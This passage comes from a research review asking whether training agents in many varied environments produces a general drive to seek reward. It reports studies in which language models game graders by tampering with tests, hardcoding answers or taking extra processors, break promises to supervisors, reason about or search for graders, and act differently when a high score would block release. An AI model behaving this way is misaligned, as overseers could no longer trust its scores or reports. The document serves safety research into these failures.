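Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found. Crosses had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. But the preference depended on the goal. An agent trained on red crosses mostly pursued crosses, while one trained on red diamonds mostly pursued red objects. Since the two studies used different networks and images, it would be unwise to assume that one kind of feature always matters more.

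Brown and Young built a simple model of how these preferences form. It gives each feature a value, adds the values of an object's features, and simulates how training on a goal changes them. For an agent that starts without preferences and trains until its values settle, the value of a new object *o* relative to the training goal *g* is

(*o* · *M g*) / (*g* · *M g*).

The lists *o* and *g* mark which features each object has, and *M* is a fitted table of how strongly training on one feature affects the value of another. With the published values of *M*, an agent trained on red crosses should value a blue cross about 63% as much as a red cross, and a red diamond about 29% as much.

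Earlier training also affected what agents valued. Agents trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still liked blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage never rewarded this. Agents trained on a red diamond and then a red cross learned to value crosses much less than agents trained only on red crosses. Red was already enough to find the goal, so there was little pressure to learn another feature. When the two goals shared a feature, their order could change the final preferences, but order explained only a small part of the differences overall. The model's average prediction error was 0.151, compared with 0.153 for a version that ignored order and 0.368 for random guessing.

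Agents trained on goals that contained two, three or four different features in total, and those trained on more features pursued more of the test objects. This is a small dose-response result about goals, but it is weak evidence for a unified drive. The agents may simply have found more features attractive, and part of the effect came from longer training. Each agent also had only one random seed, and all the tests used the same kind of maze.

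### Variety of the wrong kind

Training environments can vary a lot and still leave out the situations that separate the intended goal from other goals. Shah and colleagues trained an agent in a small grid world to collect apples and avoid monsters, with shields for protection. Training episodes lasted 25 steps, and monsters were almost always present, so shields were nearly always useful. In tests of 200 steps, the agent often destroyed all the monsters, then kept collecting shields when it could have been collecting apples. Agents trained on episodes of 100 steps behaved almost exactly like those trained on 200. The longer episodes helped because they included times without monsters, when collecting apples no longer went together with collecting shields.

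Something similar happened without reinforcement learning in Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. Shah and colleagues gave it ten worked examples of evaluating sums, each with exactly two unknowns whose values it had to ask for. It then handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly. But when they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it first asked for the value of 6. The examples had varied the numbers and letters but had never included a sum with no unknowns.

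The closest example to a test for a unified success drive involves an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in the right order in a simulated 3D world. The order changed every episode, and during training a bot often demonstrated it. The agent could also observe its past reward. Shah and colleagues then paired it with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order. An agent with a drive to find out what counts as success should have noticed the penalties and tried another order. This one kept following the bot and scored far worse than an agent acting at random. Its training worlds had varied, but the bot had always been right, so following the bot had always meant visiting the spheres in the right order. The team that developed the agent suggests training it with a wider range of bots.

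Experiments on environment diversity should therefore include in the dose how often the candidate goals require different behavior. For the invented agent that repairs code, shops and plays Sokoban, a hundred more repositories where passing tests earns reward would improve its programming but would not separate "make the tests pass" from "find out what counts as success and pursue it". A few repositories with outdated tests, where reward depends on a written specification, would separate them. The mouse experiments suggest that a few may not be enough, so researchers should report the share of training tasks in which familiar habits lose reward, along with the number of environments. They could also hold the number fixed and vary only that share.

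There are limits to how far diversity can shape an agent's goal. Shah and colleagues point out that designers would have to anticipate every relevant kind of variation, and that many features of the world stay fixed throughout training without anyone noticing. A desire for reward itself also fits whatever the training rewards, by definition, however much the environments vary.

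## Do language models trained on many exploitable environments come to seek reward in general?

Researchers have mostly looked for a desire for reward in environments with flawed grading, because the rewarded behaviour there differs from the intended behaviour. Flawed grading is common. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports that developers merged 305 fixes across 114 collections of environment code during the training run. Some publicly available environments leaked the answers to the agent, and others set tasks with essential parts missing.

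A model that exploits such a flaw is reward hacking, but it is reward-seeking only if it bases its behaviour on beliefs about what the grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues give the example of a model that skips difficult tests out of learned habit, without thinking about reward. Conversely, a reward-seeker may never hack if all its graders are sound.

Nobody seems to have trained matched models on increasing numbers of exploitable environments and measured reward-seeking in each model. The closest study trained two models on one broad mixture of environments.

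### Training on varied exploits

In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov (2026) trained two open-weight models, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120b and the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, on coding environments with flawed grading. Some were existing environments that were already exploitable or that the researchers edited. They built others from scratch, each with a particular weakness.

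Earlier experiments had typically offered one to three exploits that worked on every problem, so a model could memorise them and ignore the problem. Yudelson and Ivanov wanted the models to learn something broader, so their environments required more than a few strategies, and many exploits worked only on some problems. The models also had to find the exploits themselves, whereas in related experiments at Anthropic, researchers had first told the model about them, either in its prompt or in synthetic training documents.

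Both models learned to hack. GPT-OSS usually reasoned about how to solve the problem, wrote that it could cheat, and then reasoned at length about how to cheat. Kimi never wrote that it was cheating. It was also harder to train, partly because it was less likely to hack at the start. In one group of environments, it never found an exploit.

One set of problems checked answers in so many ways that Yudelson and Ivanov expected no single exploit to work on all of them. Both models found one anyway, by tampering with software that the tests relied on. It did not become the main strategy, though the researchers think it might have in a longer run. An experiment can therefore include many kinds of flaw and still require only one exploit, so it would make sense to measure the dose by the strategies agents use as well as by the environments they receive.

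### Where the hacking spread

The researchers then tested the models in environments not used in training. One was School of Reward Hacks, a collection from *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* by Taylor, Chua and colleagues. Its tasks are low-stakes and have exploitable scoring, and many are unrelated to computers. Another was ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that a model can pass only by cheating. A third was a chess match against the program Stockfish in which the model can cheat. In these and several custom environments, the trained models attempted exploits much more often than the untrained ones, and succeeded more often.

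In one custom environment, the model could speed up a calculation by obtaining more processors than it should have had. Hacking there rose steadily as training in the other environments continued. The model also found an exploit other than the one the researchers had in mind. It did some of the work in advance and reused it during the timed run.

The gains were large in tests that resembled the training environments or made the scoring fairly obvious, but small or absent in others. In a maze environment, the model could have looked through the files, found the scoring rule and noticed that it was exploitable. It usually did not look, but on the few occasions when it did, it exploited the rule successfully. In a number-guessing game, both models chose the highest-reward action once they found it, but they rarely explored enough to do so. In other tests, the models often tried the first exploit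 they thought of and then stopped, or misjudged what would earn reward.

Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models learned a set of transferable tricks and "some light drive" to use them, but no general disposition to maximise reward. They argue that a general drive should have raised hacking fairly evenly wherever there was a reward to game.

However, gaps in skill could also make the gains uneven. The maze is better evidence, since opening a few files takes little skill, and it is probably the closest published equivalent of the old records in the greenhouse. But training included a slight penalty for long answers, which could also explain the result if it taught the models to stop exploring early.

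There is also some evidence that the models learned more than programming habits. Hacking rose on the non-software parts of School of Reward Hacks, though the models still hacked much more in software tasks. Yudelson and Ivanov acknowledge that almost all their training environments involved software engineering, so the uneven results may partly reflect tricks that only work on software. They also say they may have trained on too few kinds of task or with too few repeats.

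One experiment added an instruction partway through training that absolutely forbade exploiting the grader. Reward and hacking fell briefly and then recovered, and the model never mentioned the instruction. The intervention might have distinguished a drive for reward from a well-practised habit, but it didn't, because either would lead the model to keep hacking despite the instruction.

### One identity or many tricks?

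Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Anthropic researchers reported in 2025 that models that had learned to hack in the company's own coding environments went on to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. Yudelson and Ivanov gave their models the same tests and found essentially no such effect, although both models became misaligned when trained instead to imitate insecure code.

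One possible explanation, according to Yudelson and Ivanov, is that a model that learns a few exploits that always work might come to see itself as a reward hacker, and that identity might spread to the rest of its behaviour. A model that learns many different exploits might instead learn a separate strategy for each kind of task and never form such an identity, so more diverse training would produce less unified goals. They say that they thought of this only after seeing the results, and that insufficient training could explain the results equally well. They also doubt that their environments were more varied than Anthropic's, as the explanation requires.

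Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) conjecture in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* that a model trained on a large variety of exploits would learn a general circuit for seeking reward, because that would be simpler than learning each exploit separately. They expect such a circuit to cause more misalignment. When there are few exploits, they suggest, learning each one separately is simpler. At the UK's AI Security Institute, they trained models from the Olmo and GPT-OSS families in environments with only three exploits. Most runs produced hacking, but misalignment was inconsistent. Among the hacking models they list, the average rate of misaligned behaviour across several tests ranged from 2.3% to 14.8%. Meinke's critical diversity rests on a similar idea, though in his model the general pattern prevails because it is learned faster, not because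 it is simpler.

The two studies differ in their environments, training methods and tests, so comparing them can't show which is right. The one starting model they share, GPT-OSS 120b, became barely more misaligned after training with three exploits and no more misaligned after training with many. So the apparent effect of diversity may largely be a difference between models. A better test would train copies of one model on, say, 1, 3, 10 and 30 kinds of exploit. It would also measure reward-seeking separately from misalignment, since a model could strongly pursue a high score without being malicious.

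### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues test whether implanted beliefs about the grader change a model's behaviour on choices with no right answer, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks in Python code. They generate thousands of documents, including news articles, memos and training manuals, that describe an imaginary world where the grader prefers one style and another party, such as the users, prefers the opposite.

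One copy of the model trains on documents in which the grader prefers single quotation marks and users prefer double ones. A second copy trains on documents with the preferences reversed. Both copies then write code for the same tasks. The measure of reward-seeking is

gap = *R*(*G<sub>f</sub>*, *D*<sub>¬*f*</sub>) − *R*(*G*<sub>¬*f*</sub>, *D<sub>f</sub>*).

Here *R* is the share of answers with feature *f*, such as single quotation marks. *G<sub>f</sub>* means that the documents describe a grader who prefers *f*, and *D*<sub>¬*f*</sub> means that they describe another party who prefers the opposite. If the first copy uses single quotation marks in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap would be negative for a model that followed the users' preferences and near zero for one that followed neither party's.

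The method needs two opposed parties because models tend to assume that everyone agrees. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* describes early trials in which the documents gave only one party's preference. The models' behaviour shifted by about the same amount whichever party the documents described. One model, which the researchers had trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that European law favoured a certain style and inferred that the leadership must favour it too. The documents never describe how AI models behave, so a model can't produce a gap just by imitating them.

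To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of GPT-OSS 120b, one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version's gaps favoured the party it had learned to please. On three other coding tests, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to weak training of that version, and the original model already leaned towards the grader.

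### What the measurement shows in models that hack

Redwood Research supplied two models, originally GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, that had learned to hack coding tasks by changing the files containing the tests. On short Python tasks, one style choice gave these average gaps in the grader's favour, in percentage points.

| Starting model | Original version | After learning to hack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120b | 33 | 86 |
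| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 15 |

These figures agree with Redwood's impression that GPT-OSS had absorbed the training more strongly than Kimi. Because the documents never mentioned test files or any other exploit, Højmark and colleagues infer that the models had acquired a broad tendency to satisfy the grader, and not just the exploit.

A gap of 86 points looks like much more than a light drive. These hackers started as the same two models that Yudelson and Ivanov used, although *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* doesn't identify them as the hackers from that study. The results can still be compatible, because the documents state the grader's preference and the model only has to act on it. In the maze, the model had to find the scoring rule itself. Hacking models may have become much more inclined to pursue a known standard of success than to look for an unknown one.

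The gap also comes from coding tasks, where these models learned to hack. Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, so a large gap in coding doesn't imply one in the greenhouse. Even within coding, the increase didn't appear on every test. Kimi's gaps were small or negative on a test that combined coding with a promise, though these estimates are very uncertain.

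### Reward-seeking during one long training run

Højmark and colleagues also had access to four saved copies of OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering. The copies came from different points in one reinforcement learning run to improve its capabilities, before any safety training. They fine-tuned 36 versions of each copy, one for each combination of three style choices, six pairs of parties and two directions of preference.

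Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew between the early and late copies, whichever party opposed the grader. The gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little, so the later copies had not simply become more responsive to everything in the documents. The increase in the grader's gap was clear in two of the four main tests and mixed in the other two.

The most striking result comes from a test of honesty in which the model must promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain file-editing tool, but needs that tool to finish the task. The researchers trained one version on documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and another on documents in which these preferences were swapped. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

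| Saved copy of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Believing that the grader rewards finishing roughly doubled the early copy's odds of breaking a promise and multiplied the late copy's odds by about 68. The gap between the two sets of documents matters more than the separate rates, because the documents dwell on honesty and both sets reduced promise-breaking in the early copy. A second test, in which the model is under pressure to falsify a report, also showed a small gap in the early copy and a large one in the late copy.

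Later copies might absorb the documents better, or think for longer and so be more likely to remember them. The researchers examined these and other explanations but found none that adequately accounted for the increase. The evidence comes from a single training run, however, and most of the tasks were short and simple.

### Reasoning about the grader

A model's written reasoning provides separate evidence from the same run. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, March 2026) studies this reasoning. It defines "metagaming" as reasoning about scoring or oversight that lies outside the story of the task, by analogy with a player who uses knowledge from outside a game to choose a move. In one example, o3 considers whether hidden tests will run after it submits its code and whether they will catch its workaround.

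Metagaming became more common during o3's training, in tests of both alignment and engineering skill. In the alignment tests, the share of answers in which the model mentioned that it might be in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although the training included no environments of that kind. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the trend, because in one test metagaming increased steadily while reasoning length stayed about the same. The model also began to search its surroundings for a grader.

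This happened although successful reward hacking remained very rare across the training environments. A model may learn to think about its grader even when the grading is mostly sound, perhaps because working out what will be checked also helps it complete tasks legitimately. An experiment on exploitable environments would need a parallel series with sound graders. Otherwise, researchers could attribute to the exploits an effect that reinforcement learning produces without them.

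Metagaming also depended on the situation. In one test, the model learned that a high score on a set of questions would prevent its release, which gave it a reason to do badly. Its reasoning about evaluation increased greatly during training in this version, but not in one where a low score would prevent release. The model's concern with evaluation therefore doesn't seem equally active everywhere, though a model with a steady interest in its own release might also reason more about evaluation when scoring well conflicts with being released.

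A model's written reasoning is a poor guide to its motives. *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* describes attempts to tell whether the model wanted reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. Almost any prompt touching on reward led to long, nested speculation about what the testers wanted the model to think, which could be interpreted in nearly any way. Safety training adds another difficulty. In the test with the falsified report, metagaming fell from 54.9% of answers late in the capabilities run to 2.7% in the released model, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had come to behave well for good reasons or had merely stopped writing its reasoning down. In a test with an impossible coding task, metagaming fell only from 62.1% to 58.3%.

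### Spread between kinds of task

Other studies test whether hacking learned in one setting appears in another. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models an arithmetic puzzle as two program files, one for the answer and one for the test. A model could solve the puzzle or alter a file so that the test passed anyway. The researchers could check the arithmetic separately from the test, so they could count hacks exactly.

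Only two of eight models learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers then trained the others to imitate about 15,600 attempts by a stronger model, of which about 1.2% happened to contain cheating. Several of these models then hacked during reinforcement learning, two of them in more than 80% of their attempts.

The hacking spread to HumanEval, a standard set of programming problems. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that contained cheating rose from 4% to 41% in one model and from 3% to 38% in another. In the puzzle, models had disabled the check, but in HumanEval they wrote the expected answers directly into their programs. Khalifa and colleagues conclude that the models generalised a disposition to exploit rather than a specific technique. The change of method is good evidence that the models learned more than a habit of repeating one technique.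 However, both settings ask for a program that must pass visible tests, so the result provides little evidence about tasks with a different source of reward.

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, found transfer between less similar tasks. They trained a model to exploit graders in one of three ways: agreeing with users who were wrong (sycophancy), padding its answers, or gaming programming tests. Training on programming alone raised sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training on sycophancy alone raised test gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%.

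Agreeing with a user and gaming a test have little in common on the surface, so this is perhaps the best evidence here that models learned something broader than a set of tricks. But the sycophancy test measures whether a model keeps to a correct answer when the user disagrees, and a model might give way more often just because the training made it less accurate.

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* measures the ability to find exploits separately from the inclination to use them. The group trained models to imitate 13 types of exploit in programming problems and tested them on 13 other types. When the prompt asked the models to look for exploits, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B each found about 35% of them. When it didn't, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, while Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. Since the two models differed this much after the same variety of training, a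 dose-response curve based on either one alone would be a poor guide to the effect of diversity in general.

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* (2026) used four games with different loopholes and found that exploits carried over from one game to another "in structured but limited ways". That also describes Yudelson and Ivanov's results fairly well.

### Why these results don't form a curve

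None of these studies varies environment diversity over enough levels to show a dose-response relationship. The table lists what each of them did vary.

| Study | What the researchers varied | Diversity of the training |
|---|---|---|
| Yudelson and Ivanov | Starting model and amount of training | One broad mixture |
| Højmark and colleagues, on o3 | Amount of training | One run |
| Golechha and colleagues | Starting model and how it learned of the exploits | Three exploits throughout |
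| Khalifa and colleagues | Starting model and share of cheating examples | One environment |
| Beigi and colleagues | Area of training | One area or all three |
| EleutherAI | Starting model and whether the prompt asked for exploits | One set of 13 exploit types |

The o3 results show reward-seeking increasing with the amount of reinforcement learning, which makes them the easiest to misread as evidence about environment diversity. The late copy had trained for longer than the early one, so the comparison can't show whether a narrower set of environments would have had the same effect over the same time.

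Khalifa and colleagues come closest to the right design, but they varied the share of cheating in the training examples. They trained matched models to imitate 2,000 examples, of which 5%, 10% or 20% contained cheating, and then put all of them through the same reinforcement learning. More cheating examples led to earlier hacking. In one small model, all three shares eventually led to hacking in about 80% of attempts. In another, hacking levelled off at about 19% with the lowest share and at roughly 50% with the higher ones. A similar experiment could vary the number of exploitable environments instead.

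Beigi and colleagues compared two levels of diversity and found that training in all three areas produced more hacking than training in any one, with 68.9% sycophancy and 59.7% gaming of programming tests. But the model trained in all three had practised in every area it was tested in, so its scores reflect both transfer and direct training. Training on each pair of areas and testing on the third would allow a comparison of zero, one and two training areas, though three levels are still too few to show the shape of a curve.

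Researchers could use the contrastive method to measure the outcome in a longer series of doses. Five doses with three repeats would produce 15 agents, and testing each on one style choice against one rival party would take two fine-tuned copies per agent, or 30 in total. Repeating everything that Højmark and colleagues did for o3 on all 15 agents would take 540 copies. The researchers would also need to run the test outside coding, where a model's habits from training should matter less.

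### Why wider training may not expose a reward-seeker

Training on more varied environments can correct many mistaken goals, as randomly placing the coin did in CoinRun, but *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* argues that it may not correct reward-seeking. A model that correctly predicts what the grader wants earns high reward in every environment, so training creates no pressure to change its motive.

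Suppose an agent repairs code in 100 repositories. In 95 of them, the tests accept only working code, and both an honest agent and a reward-seeking one earn the full reward of 1. In the other five, the tests also accept a shortcut that earns the full reward, while the honest repair is harder and earns 0.8 on average. The honest agent averages 0.99 and the reward-seeker averages 1, so training slightly favours the reward-seeker. If the developers fix the five faulty sets of tests, the reward-seeker makes the honest repairs too, so both agents earn the same reward and training favours neither. Their rewards would still be equal if the developers added another thousand repositories with sound tests.

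A reward-seeker loses reward only if it misjudges the grader or wastes effort thinking about it. When it misjudges the grader, training may correct the belief without changing the motive. For example, if developers add environments that penalise broken promises, a reward-seeker could learn that graders reward honesty in such cases and then keep its promises there. The late copy of o3 broke its promise only 9% of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, so anyone who tested it only under that belief would probably have thought it honest.

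A test that states the conflict openly can mislead too. In one example that the researchers selected, a model sides with the users over the grader because it expects the real graders to reward that choice. Implanting the beliefs through training is meant to avoid this, but it may fail with more capable models, which might notice the altered beliefs. The researchers had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably. So if they found no gap in a new model, they could not tell whether it was indifferent to its grader or the documents had failed to change its beliefs.

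## How can growing capability be told apart from a unified drive?

Suppose an agent trained on 256 environments opens the old records in the greenhouse, while an agent trained on one environment leaves them closed. The first agent may have a drive to find out what counts as success, or it may just be better at using a computer, more inclined to look around, or quicker to suspect a test. All of these can grow with the number of environments.

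### More skill and more training

Broader skill is the most obvious alternative to a unified drive, because a larger set of environments is more likely to include one that teaches something the test requires, such as reading tables or planning far ahead. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* suggests that agents keep more of their general ability when they train in information-rich environments that require long planning, though it covers too few domains to be conclusive.

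A simple control is to run a second version of each test task in which the agent is also told that the old records show what earns a high score. An agent that still fails lacks the skill to use the information. An agent that succeeds only in the second version has the skill, but in the first it either wasn't inclined to look or didn't realise that looking would help.

More training is another possible explanation, because the amount of data can easily rise with the dose. The main scaling experiment in *CompoWorld* (2026) increases both. The paper also compares two copies of a model, each trained on 1,000 recorded attempts in the same number of environments. The copy trained in environments built by combining others scored 17.5 on a banking test, while the copy trained in separate environments scored 9.6, slightly below the untrained model. Variety may not be the only cause of the difference,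 since the combined environments were also more complex.

*CUA-Gym* (2026), which concerns agents that operate computers, separates the effects of variety and volume more clearly. One copy of the agent trained on 3,000 attempts in 10 environments, another on 3,000 attempts in 80, and a third on 6,000 attempts in 80. Adding environments helped, but doubling the data helped much more. Comparing only the first and third copies would have made a gain that came mostly from volume look like an effect of variety. The researchers conclude that volume can't replace variety, but this doesn't follow without a copy trained on 6,000 attempts in 10 environments. Comparing agents at equal total training and at equal practice per environment would control for both factors.

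### Model size and diversity together

Matched agents are the same size, so size alone can't produce a difference between doses. But size can change the shape of the dose-response curve, and companies that make their models larger while training them in a wider range of environments will find it hard to tell which change had which effect.

The clearest evidence comes from AdA, DeepMind's agent for a later version of XLand. In *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023), AdA often had to discover hidden rules, such as which two objects combine to make a third. It had up to six attempts at each task in training and could remember the earlier attempts.

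In one experiment, the researchers trained agents of several sizes on 50,000 games in 4,000 different worlds. They trained another series on 50,000 games in one empty room, with 5,000 starting arrangements of the objects to keep the number of tasks similar. In the empty room, performance fell when the model had more than 42 million parameters (the weights of its transformer). With many worlds, scores kept improving up to at least 75 million parameters, the largest size tested.

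This result has several weaknesses. The empty-room series stopped at 57 million parameters, so the evidence for the decline comes from a single model size. Each series had its own test tasks. The two series also started by imitating different teachers, which were earlier agents. The empty-room teacher came from a line of more than six generations, while the other teacher had learned from scratch. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of the teachers from the effect of the worlds.

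A second AdA experiment avoids the problem with the teachers. Agents with 23 million and 75 million parameters trained for the same number of steps on either 200 million or 25 billion distinct tasks. Both sizes scored higher with the larger pool, but the larger agent gained more. Its dose-response curve would therefore have been steeper, even though both sizes trained on the same two pools of tasks.

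The best agent size also depends on whether researchers compare agents at equal training steps or equal total computation. Larger agents did better after the same number of steps. With equal computation, performance peaked at about 57 million parameters, because an agent of that size could train for 23 billion steps, while one with 265 million parameters could train for only 5 billion. All of these results measure skill at pursuing a given goal, because AdA received a coded description of its goal in every task and never had to find out what counted as success.

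Kim (2026) found a similar interaction in *Probing the Impact of Scale on Data-Efficient, Generalist Transformer World Models*, after training networks to predict how 26 Atari games respond to a player's actions. When each network learned a single game, larger networks did better on some games and worse on others. When one network learned all 26, increasing its size beyond a certain point improved predictions for every game. However, the joint network also had 26 times as much data, and these networks predict games instead of playing them.

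*How to Better Train VLAs* (2026), a report on a robotics competition, describes the same tendency in robots. Small specialised programs can beat large models when the physical setting varies little, while large models generally gain from more varied settings. The report notes that this doesn't always hold, since a small program got full marks for picking up bottles.

A larger network can also make performance jump without any change in diversity. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) trained networks of different depths to steer simulated robots to chosen places. Performance often jumped at a critical depth, which was 8 layers in one maze and 64 in another. With 4 layers, a humanoid robot fell over or threw itself at the target, and with 16 it walked there. Researchers should therefore test at least two model sizes at every dose and be wary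 of a jump that appears at only one size.

### What the starting model already knows

Matched agents also share their pretraining, but varied training may bring out more of what a model already knew. *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) shows how much earlier training can matter. Two copies of OLMo3-7B first imitated worked solutions, one from a varied selection and one from a more uniform selection. Both then had the same reinforcement learning on environments from Zeng and colleagues, including some that the imitation stage had left out. With eight attempts per problem, the copy trained on the varied selection solved 16.9 percentage points more of the problems from the left-out environments. It also solved 1,133 problems that the other copy missed, while the other copy solved only 53 that it missed.

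Differences from earlier training can therefore survive identical reinforcement learning, and the same environments might have a larger effect on one starting model than on another. Testing the starting model measures what it can do without further training, but not the knowledge it has but fails to use. A stronger control is to make the scoring rule arbitrary. For example, two greenhouses could look identical and have the same prompt, while one rewards heavy tomatoes and the other rewards saving water. The agent could not use knowledge of gardening to work out which greenhouse it is in.

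### Shared tools and interfaces

An agent may also transfer well because it has learned to use the tools that the training and test tasks share. In *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs* (2026), researchers trained models in a sandbox, an isolated computer where a model can run commands and open files. Models trained on problems from mathematics, software engineering or general material all improved to some degree in other subjects. Part of the gain presumably came from practice with the sandbox. The models also generalised better when they had to look for background material in files than when it was in the prompt.

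An agent that has opened files in 200 environments might open the greenhouse's folder out of habit. To control for this, researchers could hide the scoring rule so that the agent has to read records in one task, ask a colleague in another, and compare the results of small trials in a third. They could also combine a familiar interface with new rules, and a new interface with familiar rules. A general drive should appear in both cases, though it may be harder to act on when the interface is new.

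### Exploring, and suspecting a test

Varied training may make agents explore more without giving them a drive to succeed. In *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on five games, including Minesweeper and Wordle, and tested it on a maze and the code-breaking game Mastermind, with three attempts at each problem. After failing the first attempt, the original model reached an average of 1.64 new states in the second. A copy trained with ordinary reinforcement learning reached 4.11, and a copy rewarded for its total successes over all three attempts reached 4.69.

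More exploration didn't always bring more success. On the third attempt at Mastermind, the copy with ordinary training succeeded 21% of the time, 6 percentage points below the original model, while the other copy succeeded 59% of the time. The prompt also told the models to use what they had learned from earlier attempts, so they may have explored partly because they were following instructions.

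A decoy could help distinguish general curiosity from a search for the scoring rule. Researchers could put a same-sized folder of delivery invoices next to the folder of old scores. An agent that explores everything would open both about equally often. An agent looking for the scoring rule should prefer the scores and change its behaviour after reading them.

Agents may also behave differently when they suspect a test. OpenAI's o3 reasoned more about tests as its training continued, and more varied training might have a similar effect. An agent that suspects a test might open the records because it guesses that the testers want it to, or leave them closed because it guesses that looking counts as cheating. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) add in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that a system with misaligned goals could behave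 well in a test when that served its goals.

Researchers could make half of the test tasks look like ordinary work and half look like obvious tests, and check whether the dose has a similar effect in both. They could also count how often agents mention a test in their written reasoning, although an agent can suspect a test without writing it down. Discarding every run with such a mention would be a mistake, because reasoning about the grader is also a likely sign of reward-seeking.

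### Why competence implies knowledge but not a drive

There is also a theoretical reason to expect transfer without a unified drive. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals in an environment must have learned how that environment works. In the paper's model, the agent takes a goal and the history so far as inputs and chooses an action. A goal is a sequence of up to *n* steps, or a choice between several sequences. The agent counts as competent if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

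If an agent meets this standard, an experimenter can set it goals, watch its choices, and estimate the probability *P* that a given action leads from one state to another. The error is at most

√[ 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) ].

For example, with *P* = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.075 when *n* = 101 and 0.024 when *n* = 1,001. So agents that can achieve longer goals must have a more accurate model of their environment.

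The proof uses goals that work like bets. Suppose a valve in the greenhouse opens on 70% of attempts. The experimenter asks the agent to try the valve 100 times and get either at most *k* openings or more than *k*. The agent must first press a red button to choose the lower range or a green one to choose the higher. A competent agent presses green when *k* is 50 and red when *k* is 90. Its choice changes at about 70, so the experimenter can infer how often the agent expects the valve to open.

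*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and to environments they can only partly observe. It also shows that the agent needs to be competent at far fewer goals than the original theorem assumed.

In all of these results, the experimenter supplies the goal, and the theorem doesn't cover what the agent would pursue without one. The theorem also applies to any policy, so even a huge collection of habits would contain a model of the environment if it achieved every goal. Richens and colleagues say the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses this knowledge to plan. Agents whose goals concern only the immediate result of an action need not have a world model.

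Training on hundreds of environments may teach an agent a great deal about how software, shops and machines behave, which could help it carry out almost any instruction. Richens and colleagues suggest that an agent that has learned some simple tasks can, in principle, know enough to generalise to any task in the same environment. Adapting to new environments is harder because it also requires knowledge of causes. Still, improvement on tasks far from training can come from good knowledge as well as from a general drive.

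### Tests that separate effort from skill

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measure how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal. Their measure is

GD = (*R*<sub>actual</sub> − *R*<sub>random</sub>) / (*R*<sub>full</sub> − *R*<sub>random</sub>).

Here *R*<sub>actual</sub> is the model's average score, *R*<sub>random</sub> is the score from choosing at random, and *R*<sub>full</sub> is the score the model would get by fully using its abilities. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, using noisy measurements. The researchers first tested how well it could estimate the height of one block, then simulated how tall a tower it could build with that skill. If random choices gave a 15 cm tower, full use of the skill gave 17 cm and the model built one of 16.5 cm, its GD would be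 0.75.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models available in early 2025, and most fell short of full effort. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. The models ranked in roughly the same order across four tasks, which suggests effort is partly a general trait of a model. But all the tasks involved stacking blocks, and the researchers measured effort only toward goals stated in the prompt.

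In a dose-response experiment, researchers could compare equally skilled agents trained on different numbers of environments. Copies saved during training make such agents easier to find. For example, when the prompt points out the scoring rule, a copy from late in training on 16 environments may score the same as one from early in training on 256. If the second copy looks for the rule more often when the prompt doesn't mention it, skill in using the rule can't explain the difference. Matching agents by score could also hide part of a real effect, because a drive to succeed may itself have raised the second copy's score. Pointing out the rule should reduce this problem, since using a known rule takes less initiative than looking for one.

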